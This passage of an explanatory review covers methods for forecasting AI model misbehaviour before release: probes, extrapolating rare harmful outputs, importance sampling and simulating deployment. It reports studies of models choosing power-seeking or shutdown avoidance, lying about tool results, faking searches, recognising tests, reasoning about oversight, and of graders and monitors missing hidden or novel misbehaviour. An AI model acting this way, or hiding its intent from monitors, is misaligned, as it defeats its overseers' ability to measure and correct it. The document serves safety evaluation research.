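On a new prompt, the probe gives a forecast only if its confidence reaches q. Otherwise the AI model writes its response without a forecast. Conformal guarantees require the new and held-out prompts to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability distribution. A change in what users ask could violate this condition.

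With Llama 3.1 8B, an open AI model from Meta, the probe gave confident forecasts for 83% of prompts in a set of malicious and harmless requests, and more than 90% of those forecasts were right about whether the model would refuse. In two sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, it gave confident forecasts for 44% and 15% of the questions. Format errors were harder to predict. For one format, accuracy fell as low as 84%, below the 90% target, and the probe gave no forecasts on one of the three datasets.

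The probes were less accurate on long responses, and were hardly better than chance at forecasting whether an answer would be wrong. The weakness on long responses is a serious gap for safety, because AI agents do most of their work in long responses. In a comparison of three sizes of Llama 3, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, probes were more accurate on larger models.

Ashok and May also tested probes on unseen datasets. In multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, replacing the full response with the probe's forecast when the probe was confident lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points. However, these tests used new prompts with the same AI model. A probe trained on one AI model's activations generally does not work on another's, so a developer would have to train a new probe for each release.

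*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) points out that earlier probes, including those for hallucination and refusal, also concern the response the model is currently producing. A developer could use such a probe to stop a bad reply before a user sees it. The probe adds little before release, because a developer who has the prompt can run the model and read the answer.

### Activation-based forecasts before training

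Activations can also be used to forecast what a dataset will do before anyone trains on it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run the untrained AI model on the dataset, average its activations at the last token of each example, and add that average to its activations while it answers test questions:

ã = a + αh

Here a is the usual activation, h is the average from the dataset, and α sets the strength. The resulting share of bad answers is the forecast for the fine-tuned AI model.

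They tried this on three AI models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. Some of the datasets raised an AI model's preference for a particular animal, place or politician without ever mentioning it. For Qwen3-14B, the shares of answers naming the favourite were:

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
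| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts were close. The Reagan forecast got the direction right but missed most of the rise, and the New York forecast got the direction wrong. The average error was 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46 for assuming that fine-tuning changes nothing. In four further tests of how often Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers, the average error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for assuming no change. Both improvements are small.

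Even those gains may be overstated, because the researchers tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which their appendix says came from the strongest setting that still produced coherent text. The best strength differed between AI models and tasks. They did not fix one rule in advance and apply it unchanged to a new AI model, so the study has no external validation in the medical sense. The forecasts took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, but fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on the panda data took only 42 minutes.

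*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that activations on the test prompts, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. These activations might supply the information about individual AI models that Chen's predictor lacks. Chen's group did not use activations, which companies do not release for proprietary AI models such as GPT-4.1.

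The most detailed forecast of this kind concerns preference training, in which an AI model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features that were more active in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, and predicted that training would make those features more active in the model's own responses. On Llama 3.1 8B and one public dataset, Dolci, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the features' activity changed (an R² of 0.9). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt explained 58%.

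Those are strong results for a single AI model and dataset, but the test prompts also came from Dolci, and a change in a feature doesn't directly measure how often the model misbehaves. The researchers also checked some of the behaviours directly. Their analysis showed that Dolci rewards compliance with unsafe requests, and the model did refuse fewer harmful requests after training. Refusals also fell in three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. These findings support the warning about the dataset, but they don't show whether the R² of 0.9 would hold for the other three models.

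Bhalla and colleagues also picked out four narrower behaviours, including flattery in answers about physics and invented links in replies on sensitive subjects. All four became more common after training. But the researchers chose these examples because they were striking, and did not report how many of the other behaviours flagged by the method failed to appear. Without that number, a developer cannot tell what share of the warnings about a new dataset will be false alarms.

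## Predicting rare failures from small test sets

Some failures are too rare to appear in any test a developer can practically run. A developer might try thousands of prompts before release, but users then send billions a day. By the rule of three, 1,000 test replies without a failure are still compatible with three million failures in a billion replies. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use.

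A prompt that gets a safe answer in a test may get a harmful one later, because an AI model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five AI models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each. Some of these answers may be grading errors, since a grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to about 63% of the requests even if every reply were harmless. Still, a prompt's probability of getting a harmful answer is more informative than a single pass or fail.

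### A line through the ten riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures that have not happened yet. For each test prompt they estimate p, the probability of a bad response, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and a higher score means a riskier prompt. Because of the double logarithm, any forecast value of ψ converts back to a probability between 0 and 1 through p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

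The next step is to relate each score to its rarity. S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 prompts, roughly one in 1,000 scores as high as the riskiest prompt, and one in 100 as high as the tenth riskiest. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they look for the score that one prompt in n exceeds, Q(n). Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

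Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper prints a minus sign before b, but the plus sign follows from the fitted line.)

Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of a bad response, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Between these two points, −log p shrinks by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

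| One prompt in | −log p | ψ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 13% |

The line has a slope of about −5.68 and an intercept of about −15.58. The worst prompt in a test of 1,000 would typically have a risk of only 1%, but the line predicts a risk of about 13% for the worst of 100,000 prompts. Extending it to a billion prompts gives 67%.

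Small changes in the test results can change the forecast a lot. If the one-in-1,000 prompt had a risk of 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 4%, and with a risk of 2% it would be 29%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it somewhat more stable, but the ten riskiest prompts in a test are still a small sample that depends partly on chance.

The same line also gives the share of prompts whose risk exceeds some threshold. In the example, about one prompt in 47 million would be more likely than not to get a bad response. A developer may care more about the chance of at least one bad response when the AI model answers each of n prompts once:

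1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one bad response can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of a bad response, the chance of at least one is 63%.

### Why the line might be straight

The reason to expect a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, such as the worst flood in a century. According to its central theorem, the maximum of a large sample tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three types of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that the maximum exceeds x is

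1 − e^(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, e^(−(x − μ)/β) is a tiny number, and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is tiny. The logarithm of the probability is therefore close to −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line in x. The same holds for single prompts. Far into the tail (the riskiest few prompts), the chance that the maximum of a batch exceeds x is about the batch size times the chance that one prompt does, so taking logarithms only moves the line up or down.

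The theorem does not guarantee that an AI model's risk scores belong to the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues support assuming that they do with an analogy to the scaling laws for training loss. Picking the riskiest of more and more prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. This is a reason to try the line, but the line should be judged by how well it predicts. Even a tail of the Gumbel type can be noticeably curved over the observable range, as the tail of a normal distribution is.

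### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, the researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects and had an AI model write 100,000 prompts about each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. Test sets had 100 to 1,000 prompts, and simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000. In most experiments, p was the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling any replies.

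The baseline was a log-normal fit, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The average errors, in orders of magnitude, were:

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The line's forecast of the worst prompt's risk was within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. For the average error to be 1.7, the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Average absolute errors were still below two percentage points because most of the probabilities were very small.

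The line's errors were also safer, because it underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so both methods are biased.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports a higher success rate, with 86% of forecasts within one order of magnitude. The 86% is for tests of 900 prompts used to forecast the worst of 90,000, whereas the 72% also covers forecasts from smaller tests. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. The 86% is also based on few independent tests, because each subject had 100,000 prompts, enough for only one deployment of 90,000.

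The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, because an AI model could give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the harmful information. Their forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst prompt in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. These deployments had at most 10,000 prompts. When the highest risk was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was also above 50% three times out of four. A developer would also need to know the false alarm rate before acting on such a forecast.

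The method also worked on a model's tendency to make bad choices. The researchers wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that businesses give an AI model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. When they averaged the answers over sets of ten questions, the advantage disappeared (7 points compared with 6). This is a weakness because a consistent pattern across ten questions is more worrying than one odd answer.

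All of these tests drew the test prompts and the deployment prompts from the same source. In medical terms this is internal validation, although the deployments were much larger than the tests. Real users may write quite different prompts, and people seeking a harmful answer will change their approach when one fails. The largest extrapolation covered just under three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but checking this would require the measurements the method is supposed to replace.

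### Noise, curvature and missing types of prompt

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors come from. Leaving out a small remainder,

forecast − actual worst score = T + C − G

T is noise from the random sampling of test prompts. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts as a one-in-1,000 prompt, when it might be a one-in-200 or a one-in-5,000 prompt. On a logarithmic scale, the top prompts are on average rarer than their ranks suggest, so risk seems to rise faster than it does. With ten scores, T therefore tends to make forecasts too high. Its distribution is the same for every AI model except for its scale, which depends on how spread out the riskiest scores are.

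C comes from curvature. The line is too high if scores level off among the rarest prompts and too low if they climb faster and faster.

A forecast of rare failures can be too low because some types of prompt are missing from the test. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an unusual type that the AI model handles badly. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, a forecast based on its ten highest scores reflects only ordinary prompts and is too low. A better formula would not help if the scores on ordinary prompts contain little information about the unusual type.

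Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For each of the eleven AI models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each AI model's worst deployment size, the true risk was 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend from small AI models to large ones. These newer results are less reassuring than an earlier version of this work, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, which described over-prediction as the typical case.

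These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones's group ever used, and they predicted a mild failure, an offensive first word. Using more prompts can change the direction of the error as well as its size. In a separate analysis of a similar score on Qwen3-0.6B, one of the eleven models, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. A developer therefore cannot correct the forecast by adding a standard safety margin unless earlier forecasts for the same kind of failure show which way it errs.

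### Training an AI model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the AI model so that its rare failures are easier to predict. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large mock deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure its squared errors on the riskiest prompts in the mock deployment, and fine-tune the AI model to reduce those errors.

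An AI model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest risk rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any training signal that would directly raise a prompt's risk.

The first setting was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was of a kind much more effective at extracting the password, so a test set of 44 usually contained none. On new passwords, training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to leak less, or recalibrating the forecast without changing the model, cut it by a factor of less than 6. In the second setting, a small program had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and the squared error fell by a factor of 14. Because these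 errors are squared, the forecasts were roughly eight times closer to the truth in the first setting and four times closer in the second.

The new method made the model safer in the password game, where it lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. But direct safety training lowered it about as much, and a risk that small is effectively zero, so estimating it more accurately is of little use. In the grid, ordinary training to perform better cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 15, slightly more than the new method did. Only after recalibration did the new method cut it by more (a factor of 52, against 26 for ordinary training). The new method also reduced the worst failures somewhat more.

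A forecast can also improve because training has broken the AI model. In the first runs on the toxic WildChat prompts, forecasts improved for every AI model trained, but a check of three of them found that they could no longer answer ordinary questions. Most of their replies consisted of asterisks, which made their behaviour very easy to predict. The penalty meant to keep the AI models close to their original behaviour had applied to the wrong token.

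A gentler version of the training avoided this. It cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on the WildChat prompts and 4.4 on a harder password game. On WildChat, the AI models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The highest risk in each held-out set of WildChat prompts fell by a factor of about 50 on average, but in every set some prompts became riskier, by up to a factor of ten. This version is probably more useful, because it leaves enough risk for a forecast to matter and changes the AI model so little that its other test results may still hold.

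Training an AI model to lower its risk score can also make the score misleading, as suppressing extra heartbeats did in the CAST trial. The score in the password game covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this with 8,064 longer replies from each of several larger models. The model that had not been trained against the score leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained models never did. This is good evidence that the trained models had not learned to leak the password later in this game. But the method needs examples of the rare type of prompt during training, so it offers little protection against types of failure nobody has thought of. A developer who has such examples can also train the model to handle them properly.

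### Importance sampling

Another way to measure rare failures is to make them common on purpose and correct for it afterwards. Let u(x) be the probability of prompt x in ordinary use, and v(x) its probability in an altered mix that contains many more failures. Researchers sample N prompts from the altered mix and calculate

failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σ F(x) × u(x)/v(x)

where F(x) is 1 if the AI model fails on the prompt and 0 if it does not. For example, suppose that every failing prompt is 500,000 times more common in the altered mix, and that 500 of 1,000 sampled prompts cause a failure. Each failure counts as 1/500,000, so the estimated rate is one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need millions of prompts to measure that. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

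In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with other methods on three very small language models. Each method estimated the probability that a model's most likely next token would be a particular rare one, and could run the model about 65,000 times. The researchers obtained the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, from 4.3 billion random samples. Importance sampling was the most accurate method. The second most accurate extrapolates from activations by splitting those from each prompt into two parts and recombining parts from different prompts as if they were independent, which turns 65,000 observations into more than four billion artificial ones. The comparison did not include Jones's method, which fits a line through the highest risk scores, so it does not show whether importance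 sampling is better than that method.

Importance sampling has the advantage of observing real failures, but in the rarest cases it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They also found that the best method depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A method that tends to overestimate can be the better choice when missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, as it is for a catastrophic failure.

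The prompts in Wu and Hilton's experiments were also artificial strings with independent tokens, which made the probability of each prompt, u(x), easy to calculate. Nobody can calculate the probability that a real user will type a particular prompt. Jones's method avoids this problem because it needs only a sample of prompts.

The two approaches can be combined. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the replies instead of the prompts. They sample replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the AI model and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it. The method gave about the same estimates of p as ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the replies, so it could replace the fixed harmful sentences in Jones's experiments. It requires access to the AI model's internal workings.

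They then used the estimates to predict the worst risk among new prompts, with good results, but the test was easy. The data were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split at random into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). Nearly every request therefore had versions in both sets, and the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set. Rewording alone could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a test set with one version of each request can miss most of the danger.

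Schwarzer and Niekum warn that inducing many severe failures may be dangerous even during testing, which is their main reason for preferring extrapolation. This danger will matter more for AI agents that can run programs or spend money than for models that only write text, since harmful text hurts no one if it stays in a laboratory.

Testers without access to an AI model's internals can estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) keep the prompts that produce the most extreme replies, generate similar ones, and repeat. If each of six stages keeps the top tenth, the final group represents one prompt in a million. They used as few as 200 prompts to estimate the probability of extremely long replies from 12 AI models. However, the prompts came from an artificial distribution, and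 the researchers state that the probabilities do not estimate how often users would see such replies. Simulating deployment with realistic conversations comes closer to estimating that, but they also point out that it loses precision when failures are rare enough.

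## Predicting misbehaviour rates by simulating deployment

If a failure is common enough to show up in testing, a developer can measure its rate before release instead of extrapolating. In a method they call deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations that people had with the previous AI model, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and count the bad replies. The new model will probably get similar requests, so the share of bad replies should be close to the rate in real use. The researchers can check this a few weeks after release.

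### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. *Sample.* The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. *Replay.* The unreleased AI model writes the next reply, in conditions as close to ChatGPT's as the researchers can manage.
3. *Audit.* An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
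4. *Predict.* The researchers add any new kinds to their list, freeze the instructions for the automated graders, and count. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. *Check.* After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new AI model.

The forecast for misbehaviour c is r_c(X → Y), where X is the AI model that writes the replies and Y is the one whose users supplied the conversations. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was r_c(5.4 → 5.2). If 25 in 100,000 simulated replies are hateful, the forecast for real use is also 25 in 100,000. The researchers fit no weights to past data, so the forecast cannot overfit the way a regression on a few dozen AI models can.

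Each simulation covers only one reply, and the conversation before it took place with the old AI model. The method therefore cannot capture how users would react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### Two rivals and a registered test

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first uses OpenAI's existing test on prompts that made earlier AI models misbehave. To turn its scores into rates, the researchers fitted a separate line for each category to data from three earlier models. Three points are very few for this, and for non-violent crime the line predicted 0.7 bad replies per 100,000 when the real rate was 11.4. The second forecast, which is much simpler and harder to beat, assumes that each rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model.

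For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts for 20 categories, their hypotheses and their scoring rule. This comes close to a prospective external validation, since it applied a fixed rule to a new model in a later period, but the researchers made some of the forecasts after release. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before release. After release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

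The researchers later found two mistakes. One had weakened the forecasts from adversarial prompts. The other was a typing error in the old rate of fabricated facts (74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7), which had made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. They corrected both, although this hurt their own method:

| Forecasts | Against no change | Against adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before release (6 March) | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
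| After release, outcomes unseen (20 April) | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before release did not significantly beat either rival. The final result against adversarial prompts is barely significant, and Williams and colleagues do not call it confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective. One company made all the AI models and released them, so the study does not show what happens when a forecast is alarming enough to stop a release.

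### Which way the rates moved

The most encouraging result is that simulation usually predicted the direction of the larger changes in misbehaviour rates. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the adversarial prompts. When the researchers included misbehaviours that the adversarial prompts do not cover, such as lying about search results, simulation was right 84% of the time.

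Three of the six wrong predictions from the adversarial prompts were about extremist content. Every AI model had passed all of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremist content, simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the prompts in seven, a difference that could easily be luck with so few cases. The extremism result does show a weakness of fixed tests, which stop giving information once AI models pass them.

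### The forecast of no change

Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. In a summary for general readers, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, for example a forecast of 15 or 6.7 when the real rate is 10.

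These figures sound impressive until one does the same sums for the no-change forecast. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give:

| Measure, over 20 categories | Simulation | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real rates (log scale) | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Median error | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Forecasts within a factor of two | 15 | 13 |
| Largest error | 21 times | 5 times |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, all categories added | 1.18 | 1.20 |

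The correlation is high for both because real rates varied so much between categories, from 2.2 per 100,000 (the model mentioning that it might be in a test) to 322 per 100,000 (fabricated facts). Anyone who knows which misbehaviours are common and which are rare will get a high correlation, even without knowing how the new AI model differs from the old one. A developer already knows the old rates and wants to know how the new ones will differ.

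The registered comparison used a score that measures how surprising the outcomes were, given the forecast:

Score = −(1/N)[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

Here N is the number of real replies, K is the number of bad ones, p is the predicted rate, and lower scores are better. In 11 of the 20 categories, simulation scored better than the no-change baseline, but its average score was slightly worse. Common misbehaviours dominate this average. The simulation's penalty for underpredicting fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 was about 40 times its penalty for underpredicting extremist content by a factor of 3.5.

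Three categories largely determined the result. Simulation was much less accurate than assuming no change for fabricated facts and for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. It was much more accurate for lying about tools, a serious fault that includes inventing search results. The rate of such lies roughly tripled, from 65 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 207 for GPT-5.4. Simulation predicted 198 for GPT-5.4, while assuming no change would have predicted 65.

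Williams and colleagues point out that simulation beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split favours simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong in categories chosen because they changed. Before release, a developer can see only the predicted changes. The published figures show that simulation predicted a change of at least that size in 8 categories, and its prediction was closer to the real rate than the old rate was in 4 of them. A developer who saw a large predicted change therefore had about an even chance of doing better by ignoring it.

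### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. GPT-5.2 did it 11 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2.

To find out where such errors come from, the researchers ran a further simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from its own users. This splits the error into two factors:

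forecast / real rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / real rate of 5.4]

The first factor is the effect of using the old AI model's conversations. The second is the effect of differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, such as a search tool that works differently. The two effects can partly cancel each other out.

Most of the largest errors came from the second factor. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT's environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5 times instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. If they are right, this is good news, because a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. They also suspect that using only the most recent conversations would reduce the error from the first factor.

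The direction of the errors is more worrying than Williams and colleagues suggest. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. One was for emotional reliance, where the model encourages a user to depend on it (10.6 predicted, 32.1 observed).

A developer can correct for some of this by simulating the old AI model too. On the same conversations, the simulation gave GPT-5.2 a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, although its real rate had been 56.0. It gave GPT-5.4 a rate of 36.5, so it predicted almost no change between the models. Scaling GPT-5.2's real rate by the simulated change gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or 54.4, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's eventual real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. Across the nine categories with the necessary figures, this correction would have cut the average error (a geometric mean)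 from 1.48 times to 1.39. Assuming that rates would not change would have given an average error of 1.63 times. Nine categories are too few to prove much, and this correction was made with hindsight, but it is the same idea as recalibrating a medical predictor.

### What the graders miss

All the rates depend on automated graders. For ChatGPT, the grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which read each conversation and judged only the last reply. For misbehaviour such as deception, it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

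Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides their mistakes. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are bad and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. It will flag about 110 replies per 100,000 both in the simulation and in real use. The forecast will look excellent, although ten of every eleven flags are false. This may have happened to some extent with fabricated facts, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that release, reports that the grader for this category has lower precision than others.

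Graders that read the chain of thought can also miss misbehaviour if an AI model stops writing down what it intends. Both the forecast rate and the rate measured in the later check would then be too low. Williams and colleagues list this among the main limits of their method.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had little testing. The only new kind the researchers knew of in these releases was calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. They found in retrospect that the audit would have caught it, but it was common and therefore easier to find. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind would occur more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies, and an audit of real conversations found none. A fault occurring at that rate would be expected about 20 times in 700,000 conversations. The statistical guarantee assumes that the audit never misses anything that occurs at least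 ten times, and one past success is weak evidence for this assumption.

OpenAI estimates that the method cannot predict the rates of faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The researchers suggest using a form of importance sampling to study these rarer faults. That would not be enough if a new AI model had abilities that it would have no occasion to use in old conversations, so they also recommend investing in other tests aimed at rare failures.

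### Can the AI model tell that it is a simulation?

An AI model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. To measure this, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real conversations, in simulated ones and in a range of traditional tests, including competition mathematics, software repair and tests designed to tempt an AI model to cheat or scheme. They used three measures:

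| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, calls it a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning considers how anyone will grade or oversee it | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

Simulated conversations were close to real ones on all three measures, never more than 2.6 times apart. On the first, the figure was 5.1%.

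The first measure is the least worrying, despite the striking numbers. The detector mostly relied on format, such as exam-style questions, and recognising a mathematics competition is little cause for concern. The measure also shows only that GPT-5.2 can identify a test when asked to. The other two measures track what GPT-5.2 reasoned about while it worked. It reasoned about oversight more than 500 times as often in the alignment tests as it did with real users, which is a strong reason not to treat those test scores as rates of real misbehaviour.

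### Coding agents

Deployment is easier to simulate for chat than for coding agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, run programs or send requests over a network, and each result depends on the state of systems that have since changed. Running an unreleased AI model on the live systems would risk the damage the developer is trying to predict.

OpenAI has another AI model simulate the tools' responses. To test this, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator four aids: the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. They showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real ending and a simulated ending of the same session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator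 had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

A better judge might still see the difference. But when the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions, it misbehaved at roughly the same rates as in the real ones, which is more direct evidence that the simulation works.

The monitor that labels these sessions is better at finding familiar problems than new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor caught 97.6% of a small set of real sessions that people had labelled as severe. When the researchers removed the relevant category from its instructions to simulate unanticipated misbehaviour, it rated 95% of severe cases as at least moderately serious, but fewer than half as severe, the level at which people usually review a session.

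### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but other researchers can use WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used. Williams and colleagues had three AI models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the misbehaviour rates in those replies with the rates in real use. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two AI models would have the higher rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

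This result is useful for conversations from 2023 and 2024, many of which are very short. It is more useful to an outsider than to OpenAI, because an outsider usually cannot look up the previous AI model's real rates, which the no-change forecast requires.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were around 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. This is unsurprising because WildChat contains little of that work, but it means that predictions from public chat data are least accurate where AI use is growing.

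Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled errors for concealed uncertainty.

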